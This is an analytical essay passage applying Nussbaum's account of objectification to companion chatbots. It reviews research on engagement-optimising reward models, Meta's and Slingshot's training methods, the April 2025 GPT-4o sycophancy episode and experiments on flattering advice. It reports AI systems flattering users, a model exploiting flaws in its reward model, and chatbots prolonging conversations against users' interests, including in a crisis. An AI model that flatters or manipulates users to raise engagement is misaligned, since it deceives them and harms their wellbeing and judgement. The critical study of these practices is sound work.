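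The test is therefore whether the passenger's purpose limits what the driver will do for the fare, which the length of the journey can't prove by itself. Likewise, a chatbot company merely uses the user unless her own ends limit what it will do for engagement. If they do, it uses her as every business uses its customers.

A user's ends include what she wants from the chatbot and what she wants from the rest of her day. One user wants to rehearse a difficult conversation with her sister and then go and have it. Another wants to spend four hours on a pirate adventure. A chatbot that provides the adventure is serving that user, so her long sessions are not evidence of mere use. It is harder to judge whether a chatbot serves its user than whether a taxi driver serves a passenger, because chatbot users seldom say what they want and some have no goal in mind when they start typing.

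The test for mere use can only give a result where users' ends conflict with engagement. A change that serves both, such as making the app crash less often, doesn't show whether the company is merely using them. The best evidence against mere use is that the company gave up some engagement for users' sake, for example by dropping a feature because it kept people talking when they wanted to stop. An obvious case to examine is how the chatbot responds when someone says goodnight.

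A company's care for its users does not limit how it uses them if that care lasts only while it is profitable. Nussbaum makes a related point about slavery. An owner who regards a person as a tool has little reason left not to batter her, except that injury would make her "a less efficient tool". The stakes for a chatbot user are far lower, but a company that reduces its users' distress only because distressed users cancel is reasoning in a similar way. Its users benefit, but they would lose that protection as soon as distress stopped costing the company money. An assessor should therefore ask about harms that cost the company nothing, such as those to a user who sleeps badly but renews every month.

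The test can mislead in both directions. A company that has given up nothing may never have faced a conflict, and one that dropped a profitable feature may have done so because a regulator was about to ban it. Since outsiders can rarely see a company's motives, a standing rule that it has followed at some cost is better evidence than one well-publicised sacrifice.

### How engagement becomes a target

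A company that wants longer conversations does not need an employee to choose each reply. It can train a program to do the choosing. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain how this worked at Chai Research, whose app had millions of daily users chatting with bots that played friends, mentors or fictional characters. The underlying model was GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and is tiny by today's standards. The version they used had learned from novels and other literature, because ordinary conversational data led to bland replies. The procedure had five steps:

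1. The app logged what users did. The researchers assembled 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. For each one they recorded how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether she pressed the button for a different reply, and any star rating she gave.
2. They turned this behaviour into labels. In the simplest version, a reply got a 1 if the user answered it and a 0 if she left without answering. No annotator had to read the conversation, and nobody had to ask the user what she thought.
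3. They trained a second, smaller model on the labels. This reward model takes the recent conversation and a possible next reply, *r*, and produces *R(r)*, its estimate of the probability that the label would be 1.
4. Each time the user wrote, the chatbot drafted several replies, usually four, and the app showed her the one with the highest *R(r)*.
5. They compared versions on live users. Some people got the chatbot with the reward model and others got it without. The researchers then measured how many messages users sent per session and, for the most promising versions, how many users came back over the next thirty days.

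The reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. These gains are relative, so if 100 of 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain means 130 were.

A month-long test compared reward models trained to predict different things. The table shows each model's change relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
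|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies that kept the conversation going produced the longest conversations, but selecting replies that users did not reject raised retention about twice as much. Engagement can therefore be measured in more than one way, and a company that optimises it has to decide which behaviour to count.

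Training the reward models on more conversations also lengthened sessions further, and the improvement had not levelled off at 24 million examples. When the researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. Faster replies benefit both users and the company, so the extra engagement they produce is not a sign of mere use.

Irvine and colleagues reason that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk for longer and are more likely to come back. This reasoning isn't hostile to users, but the labels don't distinguish between their reasons for continuing. A reply got the same label of 1 whether the user kept typing because the story was good or kept typing at two in the morning although she badly wanted to sleep. A user's ends affect the procedure only through what she types or presses. Any other limit on what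 Chai Research would do for engagement had to come from outside the procedure, for instance from rules about content.

### Later practice

In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta gives an unusually full account of how it optimises its characters. The paper describes the methods of Character.AI and Replika as opaque. It covers fifteen successive versions of the model behind the characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and defines the goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth for social chat LLMs". Breadth reflects how regularly the average user was active during a test, and depth reflects how much the active users did. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions on randomly chosen users for a week each. Seven improved on the existing version by both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

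Meta's method differs from Chai Research's in what it rewards. Meta trained its main reward model on the judgements of trained annotators, who decided which of two replies was more engaging. It used predictions of users' behaviour, such as whether someone would write again within ten minutes, only as a supplement. The researchers concluded that training the chatbot directly on such predictions was unsafe, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

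Some of Meta's limits exist to protect engagement. The twelfth version of its chatbot scored exceptionally well with one of the reward models, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% with real users. Nie and colleagues concluded that the training had exploited flaws in the reward model, and they limited how far later versions could outscore their predecessors. That limit guards engagement against a faulty measure of it, so it is little evidence of regard for users' ends.

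Meta's safety rules are a better example of a limit on what the company will do for engagement. Automatic checks reject unsafe characters, prompts and replies, and Meta releases only models that pass a safety review. But these rules concern dangerous content. Nie and colleagues assess their models on engagement, safety and how faithfully the model plays its character. By these measures, a user who spends a safe evening talking with a character and later wishes she had gone to bed counts only as an engaged user.

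General assistants can go through a similar process. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply, which users do for only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave proportionately more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

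A company can also optimise a chatbot's written instructions without changing the model. *SAGE* (2026) describes a loop in which an automated system proposes new prompts for a chatbot. Between one and three of the prompts that pass clinical review are then tested against the current one on real users for about 48 hours, long enough to see who returns the next day. The best performer becomes the new standard, and the loop repeats. Each run of the automated system costs about $66 on average, so even a small company could afford to select for return visits every few days. The clinical review may well limit this, depending on what it rejects, but a two-day test cannot detect regret that sets in after a month.

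### A price on regret and a limit on regret

An invented example shows what it would take for users' ends to limit this kind of optimisation. A company tests two chatbot designs. With design A, users spend 40 minutes a day with the chatbot, and 15% of them say the next morning that they regret the time. With design B, they spend 46 minutes, and 30% regret it. If the company looks only at engagement, it picks B.

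Now suppose the company decides that regret should count, and subtracts *w* minutes for each percentage point of it:

score = minutes − *w* × percentage points of regret

Design A scores 40 − 15*w* and design B scores 46 − 30*w*, where *w* is the number of minutes subtracted for each point of regret. A scores higher if *w* is greater than 0.4. If *w* is 0.5, A scores 32.5 and B scores 31.

The company now picks the design that fewer people regret, but it still trades regret off against minutes. Its designers might next propose design C, which yields 60 minutes a day and leaves 50% of users regretting the time. With *w* still at 0.5, C scores 35 and beats A, so the company releases it even though half the users wish they had done something else.

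The company could instead set a limit, ruling out any design that more than 20% of users regret and comparing minutes only among the rest. This would exclude B and C, however many extra minutes they produced.

A heavy enough weight on regret would have the same effect. A day has 1,440 minutes, so no design can beat A by more than 1,400, and if *w* is 94, no design with 30% regret can win. But at that weight the company would turn down an extra hour and a half of daily use to avoid a single percentage point of regret, which hardly any company would do. At the weights a company might realistically choose, enough engagement can outweigh a great deal of regret.

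The reason for the weight also matters. The company may have set *w* at 0.5 because regretful users cancel, and each point of regret costs it about that much in lost subscriptions. In that case, choosing A over B does not show that users' ends matter to the company beyond their effect on revenue.

Limits also have faults. The 20% figure is arbitrary, and a company could let every design reach 19.9%. Even under design A, 150 of every 1,000 users regret their time, and the percentage does not show whether they lost an hour's sleep or a marriage. A limit on an average can therefore leave an individual user badly off. But it still passes the test at the level of the whole product, because the company refuses to do some things to its users however much engagement it would gain.

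In Meta's experiment with hearts, every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and two versions added hearts, at 0.1 and 0.3. In a live test, the lighter weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the heavier one by 28%. Both versions scored worse than the original on helpfulness and safety in offline tests, and helpfulness fell more at the heavier weight. Han and colleagues prefer the lighter weight as a healthy balance, and warn that pushing too hard for hearts can teach a model to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". On McLeod's scale, such an optimiser resembles the fertility clinic, since it gives weight to other things that matter to the user, but a large enough gain in hearts can outweigh them.

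Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) come closer to a limit in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. Their chatbot is Ash, which Slingshot AI offers for mental health support. They trained a model to make 39 predictions about what a user will do after a given reply, including whether she will voice an insight, complain or return on a later day. They then combined predictions into a single score, using hand-chosen weights, and trained Ash to prefer replies with higher scores.

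The researchers say the welfare signals in this score constrain how the chatbot may raise retention, but in a weighted sum a large gain in one term can make up for a loss in another. The limits came from decisions people made outside the sum. In simulated conversations, the weighting with the highest predicted retention (1.98 percentage points above the baseline) also led the simulated users to write shorter messages. The researchers took this as a sign that people would disclose less, and instead released a chatbot based on a weighting that had gained only 1.54 points. They also state that a rise in distress or complaints would have stopped the live experiment.

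Here a company gave up a gain in engagement for its users' sake, which is the kind of evidence the test requires. The evidence is modest, because the gain was less than half a percentage point and existed only in simulation, and most of the people who reported the decision work for the company. In a three-week live experiment with about 6,700 users in each group, the new version raised the share of users who returned the next day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned after a week by 2.60.

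Zhu and colleagues defend retention as a goal by arguing that people have to come back to benefit, and that Ash users who engage more also tend to improve more on a depression questionnaire. That association does not show whether engagement causes improvement or the reverse. Some people also use a mental health chatbot in the hope of no longer needing one, so higher retention is not obviously a success for them. As a possible next step, the researchers suggest a procedure that would improve the long-term outcome while keeping unwanted behavioural effects within a bound, which would be a limit in the strict sense.

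### Whether users get what they choose

Philosophers developed much of the case against trading in attention with social media and smartphones in mind. Bhargava and Velasquez (2021), in *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, argue that addicting people to social media is wrong because it harms them without justification, in a way that demeans and exploits them. They add that a business model built on attention gives companies a strong incentive to addict users. Their argument applies to a companion chatbot only if the chatbot addicts people, and long sessions alone are not proof of addiction.

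Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, ask whether the trade in attention is one of the markets that deserve special moral suspicion. They draw on the philosopher Debra Satz, whose criteria include whether people understand what they are agreeing to and how much harm the market can do. These criteria can apply even when users are not addicted. A user who does not know that a reward model selects each reply for its power to hold her attention is poorly placed to judge what she is agreeing to, even if she could stop tomorrow.

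Aylsworth and Castro (2021) argue in *Is There a Duty to Be a Digital Minimalist?* that people have a duty to protect their own autonomy, and so should be deliberate about how and how much they use their devices. This puts part of the responsibility on users, but if users ought to decide for themselves how long to talk to a chatbot, it is hard to see how a company could be entitled to work against their decision.

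Olof-Ors and Smit (2025), in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, extend the criticism to chatbots. They start from Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, a business model in which companies gather data about people's behaviour to predict and shape it. They argue that a chatbot that seems human encourages people to treat it as a relationship, which makes them more dependent on it and gives the company more data to collect. They count this as manipulation, meaning covert influence on how someone decides. In their view, the main harm is damage to people's ability to make decisions, whatever they decide in a given case.

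The argument is weakest where it depends on psychology, because Olof-Ors and Smit accept that it is too early for a reliable analysis of how AI affects the brain and cognition. Covertness alone also doesn't make influence wrong. A thriller writer ends a chapter where the reader is least able to put the book down, and doesn't explain the trick. But the writer uses the same trick on everyone and cannot see who is still reading at two in the morning, whereas a chatbot company can see who is still chatting.

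Defenders of engagement optimisation reply that users get what they choose. Nobody forces them to open the app, and if they stay longer and come back more often, they presumably like it. Han and colleagues argue more carefully that learning from users' own reactions lets users decide what a good reply is. They contrast this with the ordinary practice of training models on the judgements of expert annotators, who follow the company's guidelines and may not share users' priorities. This argument has some merit, because a company that ignored what users did, and gave them only what its staff thought was good for them, would not be respecting their ends.

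Different kinds of behaviour can support different conclusions about what users have chosen. At Chai Research, the replies that prolonged conversations most were not the ones that did most to bring people back. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings, the highest users could give, lengthened conversations by only 1.24%, which is within the margin of error. However, most ratings were four stars, so the model had little to learn from. In the simulations for Ash, rewarding long messages from users made signs of distress more common and drew out rumination, so a company that counted only words would have wrongly concluded that those users were doing well.

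Regret is an imperfect guide too. People sometimes say they regret an evening because they think they should, and someone who enjoyed a conversation that night may regret it the next morning. There is no obvious reason her later opinion should always take priority. But the logs record only what she did that night, so a company that learns from them alone in effect gives that choice priority without asking her. It could ask her beforehand how long she wants to talk, then check whether its most engaging design still lets her stop when she planned to.

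## Denial of subjectivity: feelings as data and feelings as reasons

Denial of subjectivity means disregarding a person's experience and feelings. A companion chatbot may ask a user how she slept, remember that she was dreading a meeting and soften its tone when she sounds low. Few products respond so closely to a user's feelings, so on the face of it the company behind the chatbot does not deny her subjectivity.

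Nussbaum points out that using someone as a tool can require attention to their experiences. A company that wants a user to keep talking has to know whether she is bored, hurt or hopeful. We would therefore expect it to attend closely to her moods whether it wants her to be well or only wants her time.

### Two ways of taking feelings into account

A dentist watches her patient's face for signs of pain so that she can stop drilling, while an interrogator watches a prisoner's face for signs of fear so that he can press on whatever subject caused it. Both take feelings into account, and the interrogator may be the better observer. He uses fear only as data, to predict what the prisoner will do. The dentist uses pain as data too, but she also treats it as a reason to stop, for the patient's sake. She need not be fond of him. Even if her mind is elsewhere, she treats his pain as a reason if she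 always stops when it hurts. A company with no affection for its users could also treat their feelings as reasons by following suitable rules.

Nussbaum's treatment of the pornographic novel suggests that, for her, taking someone's feelings into account means treating them as reasons, not just as data. The hero wants to violate someone who can suffer, so his victim's experience matters a great deal to his plans. Nussbaum acknowledges that the victim's subjectivity figures there in a "ghastly way", but she holds that the book presents women as creatures whose subjectivity matters only where it is involved in gratifying men. On this reading, a company that closely monitors its users' feelings still denies their subjectivity if those feelings matter to it only so far as they affect its own purposes.

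Using feelings as data is not wrong in itself. A poker player can read her opponent's nerves without owing him sympathy, and people have to notice another person's pain before they can respond to it. An assessor needs to determine whether the company treats users' feelings only as data.

As with mere use, a company's behaviour can show whether it treats users' feelings as reasons or merely as data only when users' interests conflict with engagement, so the relevant cases are those where distress makes people use the product more. Suppose a user writes at eleven at night that her brother has not answered her messages for a month. One reply helps her write to him again, and she feels calmer and closes the app. Another asks what else he has done to hurt her, and she talks until one in the morning and goes to bed more upset. A model that was good at reading emotions could predict both outcomes,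 and a company that treated her feelings merely as data would train it to give the second reply.

The test is what a company does when it learns that a design keeps people talking by making them feel worse. The makers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, said they would have stopped their live experiment if users' distress had risen. This rule is good evidence that they treat distress as a reason, because it would apply even if engagement were rising.

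The test does not require a company to minimise sadness. A user who is writing about her father's death may cry for an hour and want to go on. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever she sounded sad would give weight to her feelings but none to what she was trying to do. Her distress is a reason to stop, but her own purpose outweighs it. The test rules out treating extra use as something that can outweigh her distress.

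A company can also avoid the test by never finding out how its chatbot affects users' feelings. In Nussbaum's discussion of slavery, an owner may think about a slave's pleasure or pain "with a limited empathy", but someone who regards a person as a mere tool easily stops asking what she is likely to feel or how an action will affect what she wants. A company may likewise record a user's mood in every message and never ask how she felt the next morning. An assessor should therefore find out which feelings the company measures, and whether it chose them because they predict return visits or because they matter to users.

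### Whether exploiting a feeling recognises the person who has it

Some philosophers would deny that exploiting people's feelings objectifies them, because objects have no feelings to exploit. A company that profits from lonely people depends on their capacity to hope, to miss someone and to grow attached, so it would seem to treat them as subjects.

The general form of this argument owes much to the philosopher Kate Manne, whose book *Down Girl* discusses Elliot Rodger, the perpetrator of the Isla Vista killings. Tarasenko-Struc (2021) recounts in *Objectification and Domination* that Rodger recorded a video addressed to women who he thought owed him love and sex. Manne points out that his resentment seems "to hinge on the women's presumed humanity". He credited them with preferences, agency and the ability to love, and hated them for not loving him. Mari Mikkola makes a similar argument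 about rape as a weapon of war, which aims to destroy people's plans and communities and so presupposes that they have them. Ann Cahill argues that a rapist seeks a kind of anguish that only a person can feel.

Tarasenko-Struc replies that the critics falsely assume that nobody can see a person as an object while believing that she is a person, or treat her as an object while caring about her mental life. Suppose someone blackmails a man into crouching on the floor and then sits on him as if he were a chair. The blackmailer knows that the man is a person, since the threat works only if the man understands it, and may even want him to feel humiliated. It is still natural to say that the blackmailer treats him as a chair.

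However, Tarasenko-Struc accepts part of the critics' case. In "recognition-seeking domination", the dominator wants the victim to see him in a certain way for its own sake. Sandra Bartky's street harassers could have looked at her in silence, but they wanted her to know how they saw her. Such people make the victim take part in her own humiliation, and comparing this to the treatment of things doesn't fully explain what is wrong with it. Tarasenko-Struc concludes that the concept of objectification is necessary but not sufficient to explain this kind of domination.

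This concession does not help a chatbot company much. A firm that sends messages when its users are loneliest does not want them to acknowledge its power, and would probably prefer that they not think about the firm at all. Its interest in their loneliness is instrumental. A trapper who uses bait knows that the fox is hungry, but relying on that hunger does not show the fox any regard. A possessive character who insists that the user admit she needs him comes closer to Tarasenko-Struc's cases. Even then, the desire for recognition is part of the story, and the company may want no more from the scene than another half-hour of the user's time.

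Manne's argument still matters in practice because it affects what would count as a remedy. A company that exploits its users' feelings has already noticed them, so a more accurate mood detector would only make it better at exploitation. Better research into moods would help if the problem were that companies had failed to notice those feelings. An assessor who prefers to call this wrong "exploitation" rather than "objectification" can keep the same test and ask for the same changes.

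Tarasenko-Struc defines using someone as acting on her capacities, for one's own purposes, and with disregard for her perspective. Nussbaum keeps instrumentality separate from denial of subjectivity, but this definition makes a form of denial of subjectivity part of instrumentality. An assessor who adopted it would be double counting if they listed a company's indifference to distress as evidence for two independent charges.

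### How approval becomes flattery

Flattery is a hard case for this criterion because the user enjoys it. Ordinary training can also produce a flattering chatbot that the company didn't want.

After a model has learned to produce fluent text, engineers usually train it further on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the engineers adjust the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The rating is usually a weighted combination of several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

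An invented example shows how agreement can win. A user says that she is about to lend her savings to a man she met last month. A candid reply gets 0.8 for quality, and 60% of users in her position would give it a thumbs-up. A reply that admires her generosity gets 0.7 for quality and a thumbs-up from 75%. If *w* is the weight on approval, the ratings are:

candid reply = 0.8 + 0.60*w*

admiring reply = 0.7 + 0.75*w*

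The admiring reply scores higher once *w* exceeds two-thirds. Training repeats this comparison across a great many conversations, so a modest difference in what people like can become a general tendency to agree with them, even though nobody decided to reward flattery and most users like the candid reply. The thumbs-up also can't show whether the advice was good, because the user gives it before she has lent the money.

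Something like this happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, including some to how the model used memory and recent data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

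OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its checks before release measured it. The company now says it was wrong to trust trial users' approval over its expert testers' doubts. Its written standards had not helped either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification of how its models should behave has an entire section against sycophancy. A written policy against sycophancy is therefore weak evidence of how a product behaves unless the company also tests for sycophancy.

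OpenAI took its users' feelings into account when it released the update. It asked them what they liked and gave their answers a good deal of weight, arguably as reasons and not just as predictors of use. Its mistake was to let a single momentary reaction stand in for everything else that mattered to them. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

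The withdrawal is some evidence that OpenAI could put users' interests ahead of their approval, since it gave up a version that had tested well with them. But Willison notes that the chatbot's personality had become a big story and that several journalists had already been in touch about it. Embarrassment gave the company a commercial motive to act, so the episode does not show what OpenAI would have done about subtler flattery that pleased users without making headlines.

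### Experiments on sycophantic advice

The best-known experiments are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

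Three experiments then measured how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The table shows how ratings in the group that received sycophantic replies differed from those in the other group, in points on a seven-point scale. Willingness to repair means willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change one's behaviour.

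| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect on people's judgement did not depend significantly on whether the reply was warm or whether participants thought a machine had written it. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, and in the live chat they said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions.

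The main weakness is the comparison group. According to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, one version of the chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore measured the difference between approval and condemnation. Some of that difference may come from the condemning chatbot, which took no more account of the users' side of the story than the flattering one did. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

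Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot in two steps. One model wrote a reply without instructions to take sides, and a second pass removed any remaining words of approval. In an additional study with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. This suggests that Cheng and colleagues' results depend a good deal on comparing sycophancy with condemnation.

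The effects that Ibrahim and colleagues did find were on people's relationships. Their longest study followed 1,364 American adults, most of whom discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, while a control group used none. Users of the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group did (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70; *d* = 0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation). They spent no less time with other people, but they seem to have compared people with the chatbot differently. The neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13.

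The researchers chose topics in which the user had done something unwise or was considering it, so the results may overstate the effect of flattery in ordinary conversation. They may also understate its effect in companion chatbots, because the study lasted only three weeks and its chatbot, unlike most companions, forgot everything between sessions.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the fear that flattery distorts people's choices. In the study, 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to nobody.

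The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had talked to nobody. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had predicted the opposite. The chatbot with extra sycophancy brought people together less, but did not drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that users expect some flattery, discount it and learn from the rest.

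These results conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can supply facts relevant to an investment decision even while it flatters the investor. In a quarrel, it gets only one side's account, and the user may learn little from it except whether it agrees.

Whether flattery increases use is also less clear than companies' critics suppose. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Those who chose it were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, found the chatbot with extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people exchanged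 about as many messages with an objective chatbot (3.57 on average) as with a very sycophantic one (3.28). People may want only a limited amount of flattery, and it may do more to bring them back than to prolong a conversation. An assessor therefore cannot infer that a company has found flattery profitable just because its chatbot flatters users.

Most of this evidence concerns older models. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs between March and August 2025, and Ibrahim and colleagues used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet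 4.6, but it has a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. Slanted advice is therefore still normal, at least at the start of a conversation, and companies that train it away have to avoid overcorrecting.

### Whether flattery disregards the user

Flattery feels respectful at the time. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* rated the objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. A company that relied on such ratings could sincerely believe it was taking its users' feelings seriously.

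A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings would be taking some of their feelings seriously. A user who does not apologise to her sister because a chatbot told her she was right may feel better that evening and miss her sister for a year. Her later feelings are as much part of her experience as the earlier ones, but her rating of the reply will not reflect them. If the company does not know that this happens, it has been careless at most. But if it has good evidence of it and keeps the flattery because users rate it highly, it denies her subjectivity in the full sense, because it treats her later unhappiness as something it need not take into account.

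Another complaint is that flattery bypasses the user's capacity to respond to reasons. A user who explains why she wants to leave her job is asking whether her reasons are good. If the chatbot would have praised a plan to stay just as warmly, her reasons made no difference to the answer. The company has then built a chatbot that soothes her when she asks for an opinion. This fits denial of autonomy better than denial of subjectivity, because the chatbot attends to her feelings but ignores her judgement.

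An assessor can check for this by asking a chatbot the same question twice, with the user leaning a different way each time. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot slanted its arguments towards the user but still raised some on the other side, so it gave her something to reason with. A chatbot that completely reversed its advice would give her nothing to reason with. The condemning chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live chat would also fail to do so, which shows that a harsh chatbot does not necessarily respect a person's judgement.

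A defender of flattery can answer that it does neither of these things. Most people discount a hairdresser's compliments, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that many chatbot users discount a chatbot's praise in a similar way. Insisting that adults cannot cope with a little praise would itself be condescending. But users need to know that the praise is automatic to discount it this way. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and that flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser giving it as more objective. Similarly, in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI less than once a week moved less from their initial leanings.

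The defence is therefore strongest for a chatbot that flatters a little, supplies counterarguments and does not pose as impartial. It is weakest for a character whose maker promises honest advice but has trained it to agree with everything users say.

### Mood tracking, concern, agreement and crises

A company can use the same feature to treat users' feelings as data or as reasons, depending on what it does with what it learns. The table classifies four common features.

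| Design choice | Feelings are only data if | Feelings are also reasons if |
|---|---|---|
| Mood tracking | The company uses a low mood to time messages or offers | A low mood can stop a message or offer that would have worked |
| Simulated concern | The character worries about the user only in ways that keep her talking | The character also encourages her to do things that take her away from the app |
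| Unconditional agreement | The company knows that it harms some users and keeps it because they like it | The company limits it where it does harm, even if ratings fall |
| Crisis handling | The company treats the user's despair as a legal risk or as another topic of conversation | The company gives up the conversation, if necessary, to get her help |

A chatbot has to recognise despair in order to respond to it. Mood tracking nonetheless has a bad reputation, partly because people imagine an app that offers a paid upgrade to someone who has just said she is lonely. Baggot (2025), in *The Quest for Connection in AI Companions*, criticises business models that exploit people's emotions, but supports a call for developers to build emotion analysis and real-time detection of harm. A ban on reading moods would prevent some exploitation but would also remove this protection. It makes more sense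 to ask which parts of the company receive the readings. If the team that sells subscriptions can see them and the team responsible for safety cannot, the company is probably using them to sell rather than to protect users.

A chatbot may be unable to care about anyone, but that is a separate problem. We can still judge the company's choice of when the chatbot expresses concern. If a character asks every evening about the user's loneliness but never about the choir she once thought of joining, its concern suits the company's interest in engagement. Baggot argues that chatbots should not profess feelings for children at all, since they can give useful information without doing so. That seems right for a homework helper, but the same rule would abolish a product for adults who have chosen to act out a romance. For that product, it is more useful to ask whether the character ever says it is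 glad that the user has other plans.

Letting users choose how agreeable a chatbot is would probably not protect those whom flattery harms, though companies may be tempted to rely on it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawn update, says that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million people a week. That is true of tone, but when Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice, most took the sycophantic chatbot. A company that knows this and offers only a choice of personalities gives weight to users' preferences but little to their wellbeing.

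Crisis handling is the most serious case, because someone in despair may talk for hours. Baggot describes Adam Raine, a teenager who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before his death. At one point he proposed leaving a sign for his parents to find, so that they would talk to him about it, and the chatbot discouraged him. The reply kept his distress inside the conversation and away from the people who could have acted on it. One reply is not enough to show what OpenAI intended, and nothing in Baggot's account suggests that anyone wanted to keep him talking despite the danger to him.

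Baggot argues that in such a situation the product should interrupt the exchange and direct the user to human help. A company can follow this advice in form only, in ways that could still satisfy a lawyer. Its chatbot might display a helpline number and then carry on as before, or cut off a frightened person in mid-sentence. An assessor could test whether the company regards the user's despair as more than a liability by asking whether it has ever checked what people do after they see the number, and whether it changed anything if it found that they kept typing.

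## Goodbyes and refusals: autonomy, boundaries and silencing

For most of a conversation, an assessor has to guess what the user wants. When the user types "I'm going to bed" or "stop", there is little doubt about what she wants, and it conflicts with engagement, at least in the short run. The chatbot's reply is therefore useful evidence for four of the ten criteria: denial of autonomy, inertness, violability and silencing.

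### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Users can leave a chatbot by closing the app, without saying goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often people say goodbye anyway. They searched three collections of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, from "goodbye" to "gtg". Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, a chatbot that dates from 2008. They appeared in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness.

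In very long conversations, the rate rose above 50%. Longer conversations offer more chances of a match, but the pattern also makes sense because people who have talked for an hour seldom leave without saying goodbye. A company can therefore often detect when its most active users are about to leave.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four pairs of messages, after which the researchers sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They ran 200 conversations per app, 1,200 in total, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

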